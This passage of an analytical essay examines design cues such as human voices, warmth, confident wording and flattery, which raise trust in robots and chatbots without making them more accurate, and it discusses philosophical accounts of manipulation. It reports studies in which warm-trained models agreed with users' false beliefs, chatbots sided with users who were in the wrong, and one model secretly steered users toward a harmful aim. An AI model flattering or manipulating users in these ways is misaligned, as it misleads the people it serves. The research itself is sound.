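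California is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and pay a $2,500 penalty for each violation. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. If that is true, it weakens the charge that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it does not show that the precautions were adequate, because under Hand's rule a whole industry can take too little care.

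## Which design features raise trust without making a system better?

Changing how a system looks or talks is often cheaper than making it work better. Researchers test which changes raise trust by giving people versions of a machine that differ in one trust cue, such as a human voice, and comparing how much people trust each version. Early experiments used robots and cars, and many recent ones use chatbots.

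### Following a faulty robot

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a mock fire to see whether people would follow a robot that had just performed badly. Before the fire, a hidden researcher used the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, to lead volunteers to a conference room. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one.

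The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving by the doorway they had used to come in, which had exit signs.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) also describes tests of worse failures, which brought the total to 42 volunteers, most of them college students. People followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it had broken down. They questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some went where it pointed, towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

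The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure to people under time pressure. If so, people trusted it for its apparent official role, since they had little other reason to. But the experiment can't confirm this because it didn't include an unlabelled robot for comparison. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers also considered that the volunteers may have known they were in no real danger, or followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought the experiment required it. Someone who complies for these reasons may not trust the robot at all.

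The sample was also small: only 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot perform badly. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, a group of 13 would include no refusers about 5 per cent of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). So the result shows that many people will follow a faulty robot, but not that nearly everyone will.

Results from other settings are mixed. In computer simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. But Alan Wagner, a member of the team, has since concluded from simulation, virtual-reality and physical experiments that people tend to overtrust robots, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*. *Overtrusting robots*, a review by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, covers studies outside emergencies. In one, people changed their answers to match a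 robot's suggestions. In another, a robot got participants to reveal sensitive personal information and to gamble money.

### A car called Iris

Robinette's robot had few human traits. Two years earlier, *The Mind in the Machine*, by Waytz, Heafner and Epley, tested anthropomorphic design, which gives a system such traits. The study put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, a second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and a third had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice. An experimenter gave drivers in the unnamed self-driving car much the same information that Iris gave. Iris drove no better than the unnamed self-driving car, so any extra trust came from how the researchers presented it.

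The participants answered questions about trust after a drive of about six minutes. On a second drive, another car pulled out and hit them. The researchers reasoned that people who trusted their car would stay calmer, so they measured changes in heart rate and asked 42 students to rate from videos how startled each driver looked. On this behavioural measure of trust, the Iris group scored 0.68 standard deviations higher than the group with the plain self-driving car. If scores follow a bell curve, the average Iris driver was calmer than about three-quarters of the other group.

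The questionnaire gave a weaker result. The Iris group didn't report significantly more trust than the group with the plain self-driving car. A difference at least this large would occur about one time in seven even if the name and voice had no effect. Overall trust was higher for Iris, by 0.48 standard deviations, only when Waytz and colleagues combined the questionnaire with the physical reactions. A pleasant voice may also calm people without convincing them that the car drives well, so the study is better evidence that Iris relaxed people than that it changed their opinion of the car's driving.

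Waytz and colleagues attribute the effect to a social reflex. People who hear a voice tend to imagine a mind behind it, and they expect something with a mind to notice hazards and plan ahead. The Iris group did rate their car as smarter and better able to anticipate events. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Gulati and Oliver, 2026) traces the reflex back to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966 to which users readily attributed intentions and authority.

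After the crash, the Iris group also held the car and its makers less responsible than the group with the plain self-driving car did. Milder blame was fair in this case because the other driver had caused the crash. The experiment did not test whether a name and a voice also soften blame when the car is at fault. If they do, manufacturers would have a further reason to use them.

### The trust gap

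Waytz and colleagues did not measure how well people expected the car to drive as a percentage, so nobody can say whether Iris's drivers trusted it too much. For that, researchers need to compare people's beliefs with the facts. The trust gap is the difference between the two:

trust gap = believed accuracy − actual accuracy

If a chatbot answers tax questions correctly 80 per cent of the time and its users believe exactly that, the gap between their belief and its accuracy is zero. Suppose the developer then rewrites its answers in a more confident tone, and users come to believe it is right 95 per cent of the time. Its accuracy is still 80 per cent, so the gap is now 15 percentage points. The developer could instead let the chatbot consult the current tax rules, which raises its accuracy to 95 per cent, and publish the test results so that users' belief rises to match. The gap would then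 still be zero. A survey that measured only how much people trust the chatbot would rate the two redesigns as equally successful.

Suppose acting on a right answer saves a user $20 in accountant's fees, while acting on a wrong one costs her $180 in penalties. By the betting formula from the first section, she should rely on the chatbot only if it is right more than 90 per cent of the time. She pays the accountant before either redesign and relies on the chatbot after either one. She then loses an average of $20 per question with the confident tone (0.8 × $20 − 0.2 × $180), but gains an average of $10 with the more accurate chatbot (0.95 × $20 − 0.05 × $180).

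The gap can also be negative. If the developer raises the chatbot's accuracy to 95 per cent but a user still believes it is 80 per cent, the gap is −15 points and she keeps paying the accountant unnecessarily. A more confident tone would then help her by bringing her belief closer to the truth.

The average gap between users' confidence and a system's accuracy can be zero even when users trust some answers too much and others too little. If users are 90 per cent sure of half the answers and 50 per cent sure of the rest, but 70 per cent of each half are right, average confidence and average accuracy are both 70 per cent, yet users are off by 20 points on every answer. A standard measure called expected calibration error includes these errors. It groups answers by how sure users were and averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by the number of answers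 in the group. In this example, it is 20 points.

### Longer and more confident answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States answers from three language models, each with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Each participant judged answers to 40 questions. Some questions were multiple-choice, on academic and professional subjects, and others were short-answer trivia.

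People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally thought the multiple-choice answers were more accurate than they were. They were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, they would have rated the right one higher only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. Developers could therefore have used those probabilities to give users a useful warning about doubtful answers, which the explanations left out.

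In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", whether or not their answers were correct. They also varied the length, from bare statements of about nine words to explanations of typically 64 to 115 words. People believed confident answers more, and long explanations more than short ones, but the extra length did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

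Confident wording raises trust because experts usually sound surer than novices, so listeners take confidence as a sign of competence. That is reasonable when speakers face consequences for being confidently wrong, but a developer can make a chatbot sound sure of everything with one line of instructions. Longer answers may also raise trust, because people who know little about a subject usually have less to say about it. Gulati and Oliver instead emphasise how easy text is to process. They argue that users take smooth, grammatical and relevant text as a sign of intelligence, and that one good quality, such as fluency or politeness, leads people to assume others, such as accuracy. They base this explanation on earlier research and did not run their own experiment.

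Confident wording can also make trust more accurate, but only if the developer ties it to how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues used answers they had already collected to estimate what would have happened if people had seen "not sure" only when the model's internal confidence was low, and "sure" only when it was high. People's beliefs would have been closer to the truth, and they would have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

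Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' beliefs but not their decisions, because most of them did not know the subject. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also had to answer each question themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions.

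The size of the overestimate probably doesn't carry over to everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, and the two models in the multiple-choice experiments got only 55 and 50 per cent of them right. People with an accurate general opinion of these models would still have overestimated them on questions this hard. Current models would also answer far more of the questions correctly. That would shrink the overestimate if people's beliefs stayed the same, but it would not make anyone better at spotting the remaining errors.

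Some children seem to make the same link between confidence and trust when they design chatbots. In workshops described in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 pupils built chatbots and could set how confident the chatbots sounded. Pupils aged 10 to 13 chose more confidence than those aged 14 to 18, though the groups had only 24 and 15 members. Some pupils deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy because they did what their makers intended. Ozturk and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which learners accepted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot when it expressed uncertainty.

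### Warm models make more mistakes

In these experiments, the cue changed people's beliefs but not the system's accuracy. A cue can also make the system worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten with more empathy, informal language and reassurance, while trying to keep the content the same. They trained five language models on these warmer replies and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

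The warm versions made more mistakes on all four sets, with the chance of a wrong answer rising by an average of 7.4 percentage points. It rose by 8.6 points on the medical questions, where errors could do the most harm, and by 4.9 on general knowledge. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original versions grew to 11.9 points. The warm versions were also more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs. In the paper's example, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm version sympathizes and then agrees.

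Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the models pick up a habit from the human writing they are trained on. People who want to seem kind often soften the truth or avoid contradicting others, so training a model to sound warmer may also make it more likely to do these things. To check whether the extra training itself was the cause, the researchers trained three of the models on a cold, concise version of the same conversations. These models did about as well as the originals or better.

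Warmth in this study means the degree to which a model's replies lead people to infer good intentions, so it is a trust cue by definition. But Ibrahim and colleagues measured the models' errors, not how much users trusted them. If users' beliefs didn't change, a 7.4-point drop in accuracy would widen the trust gap by 7.4 points, and the gap would widen by more if warmth also made users more trusting.

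A developer could easily miss the problem because nearly all the warm models scored about as well as the originals on common tests of broad knowledge and mathematics. The errors appeared in open-ended answers and increased when users expressed sadness or mistaken opinions, which such tests seldom include.

Warmth may not always make a model less reliable. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports weaker and less consistent effects when the researchers instructed two models to be warm rather than retraining them. They also did not try to train a model for both warmth and accuracy, as a careful company might, and the five models they studied are no longer among the best. Still, the results show that making a model friendlier can be harmful, so a developer who does this should test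 its accuracy again, including with upset and mistaken users.

### Flattery

Chatbots can also win trust by telling people they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often models do this. They tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average.

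The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half talked to a version that approved of what they had done, and half to one that disapproved. Those who talked to the approving version were 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

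They also trusted it more. Ratings of its capability and reliability were 8 per cent higher than for the disapproving version, and ratings of its moral integrity were 9 per cent higher. Each difference was a little under half a point on the scale from 0 to 7. Participants were also 13 per cent more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

Cheng and colleagues point out that praise is rewarding, and that people tend to judge an algorithm as fairer when it decides in their favour. People also judge an adviser by whether it shares their opinion. Someone who believes she behaved well has some reason to think that an adviser who agrees with her has good judgement, but she is mistaken to treat the agreement as evidence when the chatbot would have agreed with almost anyone. In the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), participants mentioned objectivity about as often when describing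 the approving chatbot as when describing the disapproving one.

The experiments compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one but included no neutral chatbot. For the live conversations, researchers told the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from people's dislike of a harsh critic, and a chatbot that gently pointed out the other person's side might have lost less trust. Cheng and colleagues say they found neutral replies hard to use because participants often took them as approval.

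People trusted a chatbot that approves of whatever the user did more than one that sometimes objects, although the first is a worse adviser. The direction of the trust gap is therefore fairly clear, but these results don't give its size in percentage points, because the participants rated the chatbots on a scale and their conflicts had no official right answer.

### When human-like design does not raise trust

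Cheng and colleagues also tested tone, in an experiment where 804 people read advice that was either flattering or disapproving, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Whether the advice was flattering mattered more than its style. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made, the human-like style had no significant effect of its own on either kind of trust, though it did slightly change how flattery affected people's ratings of the model's morality.

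Outside the United States, human-like design may even reduce trust. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 3,500 people across ten countries had open-ended, real-time conversations with a chatbot. Making the chatbot more human-like led people in every country to attribute more human characteristics to it, but did not raise trust everywhere. Design choices that increased trust or engagement in one country could reduce them in another.

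This result suggests that people don't automatically trust whatever seems human, since trust did not rise everywhere that the sense of humanness did. It seems that people can accept a machine as more human-like and then judge its manner as they would a person's. Whether they find that manner charming or presumptuous may depend on where they live. The differences between individual countries are less certain than the overall pattern, since 3,500 people spread evenly over ten countries would be only 350 in each.

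INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* describes a theory from business research that gives another reason why human likeness might backfire. In this theory, a name and a voice make an AI seem to act on its own choices. This can make it look more capable, but it also makes people fear betrayal, which hurts more when it seems deliberate. The theory also predicts that people will base their trust on a system's designer if they see little agency in the system, and on the system itself if they see a lot. If that is right, Iris's name may have drawn attention away from the company behind the car, which would fit the milder blame after the crash.

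Gulati and Oliver suggest that a human face might even reduce trust in a chatbot. People may speak more freely to plain text because nobody seems to be looking at them. They offer this as one possible reason why companies seem reluctant to give their chatbots faces. This is still a conjecture, but human likeness includes several features, such as a voice, a face, a name and a friendly tone, and each could have a different effect.

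The difference between the car and the chatbots may also arise because even the most machine-like chatbot in these experiments wrote fluent sentences, something only people could do until recently. Adding warmth to such a chatbot is a smaller change than giving a voice to a silent car.

### What people say and what they do

Several of these studies measured stated trust, which is what people report in a questionnaire. Others observed reliance, such as following a robot or adopting a chatbot's answer. Stated trust and reliance often don't match. Aroyo and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem and others in which a robot behaved erratically and then made odd requests, including some to damage property or reveal information. Participants rated the faulty robot less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were just as willing to do what it asked.

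Cheng and colleagues gave 801 people advice written by an AI, but told some of them that a person had written it. People rated the supposed human as more trustworthy, especially on morality, where the difference was about one point on the scale. Yet flattery influenced them just as much when they believed it came from an AI. Labelling an adviser as an AI may therefore lower the trust people report without protecting them from bad advice.

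Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75 per cent of those who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received flattering advice. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although actually apologising to a friend is harder than writing an apology for researchers.

Reliance can also mislead researchers about trust, since Robinette's volunteers may have been polite and many of Steyvers's participants had no better answer than the model's. To find out whether a redesign has caused overtrust, a developer therefore has to ask people how accurate they think the system is, watch whether they check it, and compare both with its real error rate.

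### Whether the effects last

None of the main experiments followed people for long. Robinette's volunteers met the robot minutes before the alarm, Waytz's drove for about 12 minutes, and Cheng's had one short conversation. Cheng and colleagues measured whether people intended to return to the flattering chatbot but didn't track whether they did. Gulati and Oliver call for studies that follow users over time, because repeated use may change how people make decisions.

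The effects could fade as people gain experience. They may stop noticing a car's voice, and flattery may please them less once they notice that the chatbot flatters everyone. But attachment may grow with use, as it may have for some of the people who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o.

Experience corrects overtrust only if people find out about the errors. After the confident redesign, users of the tax chatbot expect one error in 20 answers, but it makes four on average. A user who checks 20 answers will probably realise that something is wrong, since a chatbot that was right 95 per cent of the time would have less than a 2 per cent chance of making four or more errors. But a user who believes the chatbot is 95 per cent accurate has little reason to check. If she checks only one answer in 20, she will have to receive 400 answers to collect the same evidence.

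## When does designing for trust manipulate users?

Developers can use warmth, confidence and flattery to make people trust a system more, whether or not it deserves it. Critics say this manipulates people, even when nobody tells them anything false. Whether the critics are right depends partly on what manipulation is, which philosophers disagree about.

Suppose a company makes a phone assistant that checks whether medicines are safe to take together. A retired man with five prescriptions asks it about a new painkiller, and it answers in a warm recorded voice. The company chose the voice after finding that users trusted it more than plain text, although it makes no difference to how well the assistant checks medicines.

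### Definitions of manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion and from rational persuasion, which works by giving people reasons. Guilt trips, nagging and making someone doubt her own judgement fall between coercion and rational persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates the question of which influences are manipulative from that of when manipulation is wrong. A design cue that encourages users to trust a robot might therefore be manipulative without being wrong.

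On one definition, manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case if it worked as well as people imagine. The assistant's voice seems to fit too, because it puts the man at ease without his inferring from it that the assistant is accurate. But if bypassing reason means shutting it out completely, hardly anything qualifies. The voice wouldn't, because the man is still thinking about the painkiller and could ring his pharmacist.

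The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a looser version, in which influence is manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage people's capacity to reflect. This makes manipulation a matter of degree, but it still misses cases that rely on people's reasoning. For example, a company might display a certificate from a testing body it secretly owns so that users will conclude that independent experts have approved the product.

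Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. If a robot's voice makes a user more trusting, he hears the voice but probably doesn't know it has that effect. On this definition, most trust cues that work are manipulative until someone explains them to users. Explaining the voice's effect would end the manipulation, even if the voice still made the user more trusting.

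Exposing an influence seems to weaken it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a language model that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. Some participants used an interface that labelled the model's manipulative tactics during the conversation and explained the hidden incentive each might serve. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the model's aim than the other participants' beliefs did. If manipulation has to be hidden, any influence the labelled tactics still had was not manipulation.

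In *(Online) Manipulation*, Michael Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. He borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which Janice plans a trip to New York and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. Janice can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels. Most people would call this manipulative even though her father hides nothing.

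Klenk proposes that manipulators are indifferent to whether people see good reasons. As he sets out further in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, they do not choose their method of influence for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. Janice's father, for instance, picks the remark most likely to keep her at home, not one that would help her judge how dangerous New York is. Klenk originally called this carelessness, but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he dropped the word because it suggested laziness, when many manipulators are clever schemers.

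On Klenk's definition, whether the voice is manipulative depends on why the company chose it. If the company tested five voices and picked the one that helped older users understand the warnings, it would not be indifferent to their reasons. If it instead picked the voice that made people least likely to double-check, it would be indifferent, even if both tests led to the same recording.

A company can also manipulate people with features that look honest. In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, Klenk (2023) argues that this is possible even when a company reveals what influenced an algorithm's output. In *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, Wall, Matzen and colleagues use the term "trust junk" for visual features that raise trust but have no meaningful connection to the underlying model or data. They cite research in which uninformative explanations raised trust as much as informative ones.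 A company that knew of this result and supplied empty explanations because they were cheaper would be indifferent in Klenk's sense.

Klenk's definition may be too broad. A dentist who plays soothing music influences patients without revealing any reasons to them, and few would object. Klenk has to either exempt such cases or accept that some manipulation is harmless. His definition also depends on motives, which outsiders can rarely see, although a company's records may show which measurement it used to choose between two designs. It is still the most useful of the definitions here, because it covers manipulation that isn't hidden and explains why the same feature can be manipulative in one case and not in another.

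### Schwengerer's argument against easy design

In *Promoting Vices*, Lukas Schwengerer extends the criticism to ordinary user-friendly websites. He uses Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude and the extended mind thesis, which holds that tools outside the head, such as a notebook someone always carries, can become part of that person's thinking.

Tools can be more or less integrated into someone's thinking. The philosopher Richard Heersmink lists eight respects in which this is so, including how often a person uses the tool, how long they have had it, how personalised it is and how little effort it takes to operate and understand. Only one of the eight, trust, concerns whether the tool's information is correct. In theory, someone could use a website all day with no effort and still doubt what it says. Schwengerer argues that people are bad at this:

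1. Websites are tools that people can integrate into their thinking.
2. User-friendly design increases this integration in respects other than trust, mainly by making a site quick and easy to use.
3. Integration in those respects generally makes people trust the site more, to a degree that their evidence does not fully justify.
4. User-friendly design therefore generally promotes too much trust in a website and its content.
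5. People who trust too much take too little care over what they believe, so others can manipulate them more easily.

Readers who reject the extended mind thesis can instead treat a website as a kind of testimony, since the argument depends mainly on the third premise either way. Schwengerer supports that premise with research on processing fluency, which is how easily people take in information. In one experiment, people were more likely to accept statements such as "Lima is in Peru" when the colour of the text made them easy to read. In another, people rated unfamiliar sayings that rhymed, such as "Woes unite foes", as more accurate than versions that didn't, such as "Woes unite enemies". Readers also judge writers to be less intelligent when they use needlessly complex words.

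These experiments show that a single statement can seem truer when it is easy to process and people have little other information. They are weaker evidence about a website someone has used for years, because a regular user may remember its mistakes. The rhyme effect appeared in people who had not been warned about it, so it may be a habit that people can correct.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the third premise, because more trust is not necessarily too much trust. If readers underrate a clumsy but accurate site, an easier version may bring their beliefs closer to the truth, as a more confident tone would for someone who underrated the tax chatbot. Schwengerer replies that merely repeating a statement makes people believe it more. This shows that trust can rise without evidence, but not that it ends up too high. His conclusion is better supported where people already overestimate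 a system, as many did in the chatbot experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

The argument seems too broad, since it applies equally to road signs and well-organised textbooks. A teacher who writes in short, clear sentences makes students more likely to believe her, but she isn't manipulating them. Schwengerer doesn't want illegible websites either, and he admits that he hasn't shown how much excess trust there is. He suggests limiting some conveniences, such as personalisation through tracking cookies, or giving users a conscious reason for doubt. Europe's cookie notices may already do this by accident. But large companies can design notices that are easy to dismiss, so he thinks the notices should be standard across sites.

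Klenk's definition lets critics object to some convenient designs without condemning all of them. A developer who enlarges the text of a medicine warning helps people see a reason for caution. A developer who removes the list of sources because users who open it ask awkward questions simplifies the screen, but does so to hide reasons from them. Schwengerer's most convincing point is that even honest convenience can make people less watchful, which someone else may then exploit.

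### Whether a neutral design is possible

Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forcing them, often reply that no presentation is neutral. A surgeon can say that 90 per cent of patients survive an operation or that 10 per cent die, and if she says both, one has to come first. Some evidence suggests that patients agree to the operation more often when they hear the survival rate. Likewise, designers must give the medicine assistant some voice or none, and either choice will affect how much people trust it.

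Critics can't reasonably demand a design with no effect on trust, but that doesn't make every design acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train who is travelling to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, a company may say that its assistant had to have some voice, but it still needs a good reason for the one it chose.

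### Dishonest anthropomorphism

*Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017) made "honest anthropomorphism" one of five principles for protecting privacy from home robots. Its example is a robot that turns its eyes away, as a polite person would, while a hidden camera keeps recording. *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (Leong and Selinger, 2019) developed the idea into a classification of dishonest anthropomorphism and the harms it can cause. People respond automatically to human-like features, so they expect a robot with those features to have human abilities. Someone who sees a robot look away doesn't expect it to keep watching her, or to see in infrared.

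Human-like behaviour can also be informative. McKenzie-Lefurgey, Szilagyi and Young (2025) mention robots that hesitate before acting, which gives people time to react. Bystanders can correctly take the pause as a sign that the robot is about to act.

John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, thinks critics have lumped together different kinds of deception. He counts a robot as deceptive if it uses a signal in a way that violates people's normal expectations of that signal, and if this serves some ulterior end, whether the robot's or another party's. What the signal is about gives him three categories:

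| Kind of deception | What the robot misleads people about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External state | Something in the outside world | A diagnostic robot tempts a patient into unnecessary treatment |
| Superficial state | A feeling or ability it lacks | A robot expresses love but feels nothing |
| Hidden state | An ability it has but conceals | A robot looks away but keeps filming |

Danaher thinks external state deception raises no special problem, because the same rules should apply to a robot as to a person who misleads someone about the world. He thinks superficial state deception is usually not deception, based on a theory he calls ethical behaviourism. Nobody can look inside another person's mind, so we have to judge even a loving partner by their behaviour. If a robot behaves consistently and completely as though it cares about someone, that person is justified in treating its care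 as genuine. Painted eyes would not be enough to show that a robot can see, but it might be enough if the robot followed someone around the room and described her clothes.

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist who studies people's relationships with machines, takes the opposite view, that "simulated love is never love". Danaher's theory rightly challenges the assumption that a machine's feelings must be fake because it isn't made of flesh. But behaviour is strong evidence of a feeling only when nothing else explains it as well. A language model may write caring messages because its developer trained it on the writing of people who cared. Danaher's demand for consistency is more useful in practice, because a user can notice when an assistant professes concern and then recommends something bad for her.

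Danaher takes hidden state deception much more seriously and calls it a form of betrayal. The philosopher Avishai Margalit distinguishes thin relations, such as buying something in a shop, from thick ones, such as friendship, which involve a shared history and duties of loyalty. Companies market some robots as companions, and people come to share part of their lives with these robots. He concludes that spying by such a robot is worse than the same spying by a website, because the company has used the appearance of friendship to do it.

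He also recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, which he calls the Cyrano de Bergerac question. In the play, a man writes love letters on behalf of a better-looking rival, and the woman falls in love with someone who doesn't exist. In research described by AIhub, almost 500 people judged different types of robot deception, and they usually blamed third parties such as developers for the types they found unacceptable.

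Even if Danaher is right about robots' feelings, he has not shown that displaying them is harmless. Deception and manipulation are different, and a company could exploit sincere affection as easily as fake affection. If the medicine assistant really did care about the retired man, its maker could still use that affection to sell him vitamins.

### Compassion and guilt on display

In *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, Joseph Masotti explains why displays of emotion are such effective trust cues. People who show compassion usually want to help, and people who show guilt about a mistake usually mean to do better, so it makes sense to trust a stranger who sounds concerned more than one who offers help in a monotone. Chatbots can produce the same displays without the motives, which Masotti calls the Emotions-Trustworthiness Gap.

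Masotti imagines a man called Alan who tells a chatbot about his poor mental health. The chatbot says that his troubles hurt it and that it will be there whenever he needs it, and its on-screen face smiles reassuringly. Alan starts to depend on it. The company could shut the chatbot down next month, or use his trust to sell him things he doesn't need. Masotti adds that even if the chatbot turned out to be reliable, its show of compassion would have given Alan no evidence of that.

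Masotti himself considers a remedy, which is for developers to make such displays accurate. The agent's emotional expressions would always match how it was going to behave, and the company would guarantee this. The medicine assistant might sound worried only when it had found a dangerous combination, and confident only when its information about both drugs was complete, so the man could learn something from its tone of voice.

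Masotti sees two practical obstacles. People in different cultures read emotions differently, so enthusiasm may win over Americans but not Japanese users. An agent also can't guarantee its own future, because its owner can alter or delete it. This second obstacle is serious for a chatbot that promises lifelong support, but it matters less for one that sounds alarmed about a painkiller, because the alarm only has to be accurate at the time. The company would also have to test whether training for an expressive voice made the answers worse, as training for warmth did in experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues.

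### Deception nobody intended

The computer scientists Amanda and Noel Sharkey argue that deception doesn't require intent, so friendly robots can deceive people even though many of their designers mean no harm and would be offended by the accusation. A moth's colouring deceives birds without the moth intending anything. Some care homes give dolls to people with dementia, and some residents believe the dolls are real babies and give up their own beds to them. The toy makers never planned for residents to form this false belief.

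Tom Sorell and Heather Draper argue that Paro, a furry robot seal that comforts older people, does not deceive them, because it works without anyone intending to make people think it is a real seal. The Sharkeys answer that a person who believes a robot cares about her is mistaken, whatever the designers intended. They judge a deception by its effects. For example, relatives may visit less often because a robot seems to be company enough, or a school may put a robot in charge of children because it appears to understand them. The Sharkeys therefore want makers of robots for vulnerable people to provide evidence that their products do no psychological harm, as drug companies must.

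Their test helps decide whether a design is wrong, but not whether it manipulates. The makers of the dolls did not manipulate the residents. On Klenk's account, though, a company would be manipulating its customers if it learned that lonely customers thought its robot loved them, and then kept the features responsible because they sold well. This would be true even if the company never set out to deceive them.

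### People who know it is a machine

One defence of human-like machines is that many users know what they are dealing with and enjoy the pretence, like the audience at a magic show. The Sharkeys accept this defence for people who understand robots reasonably well, but not for very young children or people with dementia. Other adults may also understand less than the defence assumes. Masotti cites a study in which 67 per cent of participants thought it at least possible that ChatGPT was conscious.

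Knowing that something is a machine also doesn't stop people from responding to it socially. Masotti describes research in which people gave computers overly polite feedback while denying that computers have feelings. In another study, Turkle and her colleagues showed 30 children the inner workings of a robot called Cog. For about half an hour, one of its developers explained how it tracked eye movements and imitated people. Within minutes of this demonstration, the children were competing for its attention again.

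Someone can consent to the pretence without consenting to everything a company does with it. A woman who enjoys her digital companion's affection may have agreed to be entertained, but that doesn't mean she agreed to let it influence what she buys.

### Patients and learners

Trust can also be good for people. Robot pets such as Paro can improve vulnerable people's well-being, and a child may read more to a robot that seems to listen. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, try to say how much pretence such benefits justify. They propose four levels:

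| Level | How the system presents itself | When it may be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | As a machine, like a robot vacuum cleaner | No deception to justify |
| 1 | Human-like, but openly "just a robot" | The standard for most uses |
| 2 | As though it had aims of its own, like a coach who believes in the user | With a strong reason, such as learning or health |
| 3 | As having feelings and a lasting self | Only in rare cases, such as preventing a suicide |

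At Level 3, a system might tell a suicidal person "I will miss you if you die". Most people would forgive that lie if it saved a life. Level 2 is harder to judge. A reading robot that tells a child it learns a lot from her may encourage her, but someone will eventually have to explain that this wasn't true. Babel and colleagues call this the "Santa Claus AI" problem.

A good result may justify manipulating someone, but it doesn't make the act less manipulative. The developer still has to prove that the benefit is real and that a more honest design would not achieve it, which may sometimes be impossible. Babel and colleagues acknowledge research that casts doubt on whether a robot can work well as a tutor or companion while openly denying that it has any agency.

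The levels are a poor guide to manipulation in general, because they rank systems by how human they claim to be. The medicine assistant could remind the man every day that it is only a program and still steer him towards a useless supplement.

### One voice on three assistants

The medicine assistant could be built in three versions, all with the same warm voice. The reliable version detects 98 per cent of dangerous combinations, and the unreliable version detects 70 per cent. The selling version is as accurate as the reliable one, but after each check it tells the man how much it worries about him and recommends a supplement that costs $30 a month. It doesn't mention that its maker earns a commission.

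| Definition of manipulation | Reliable version | Unreliable version | Selling version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Manipulative to the extent that the voice stops him reflecting on the answers | The same | The same, and it may also stop him reflecting on the purchase |
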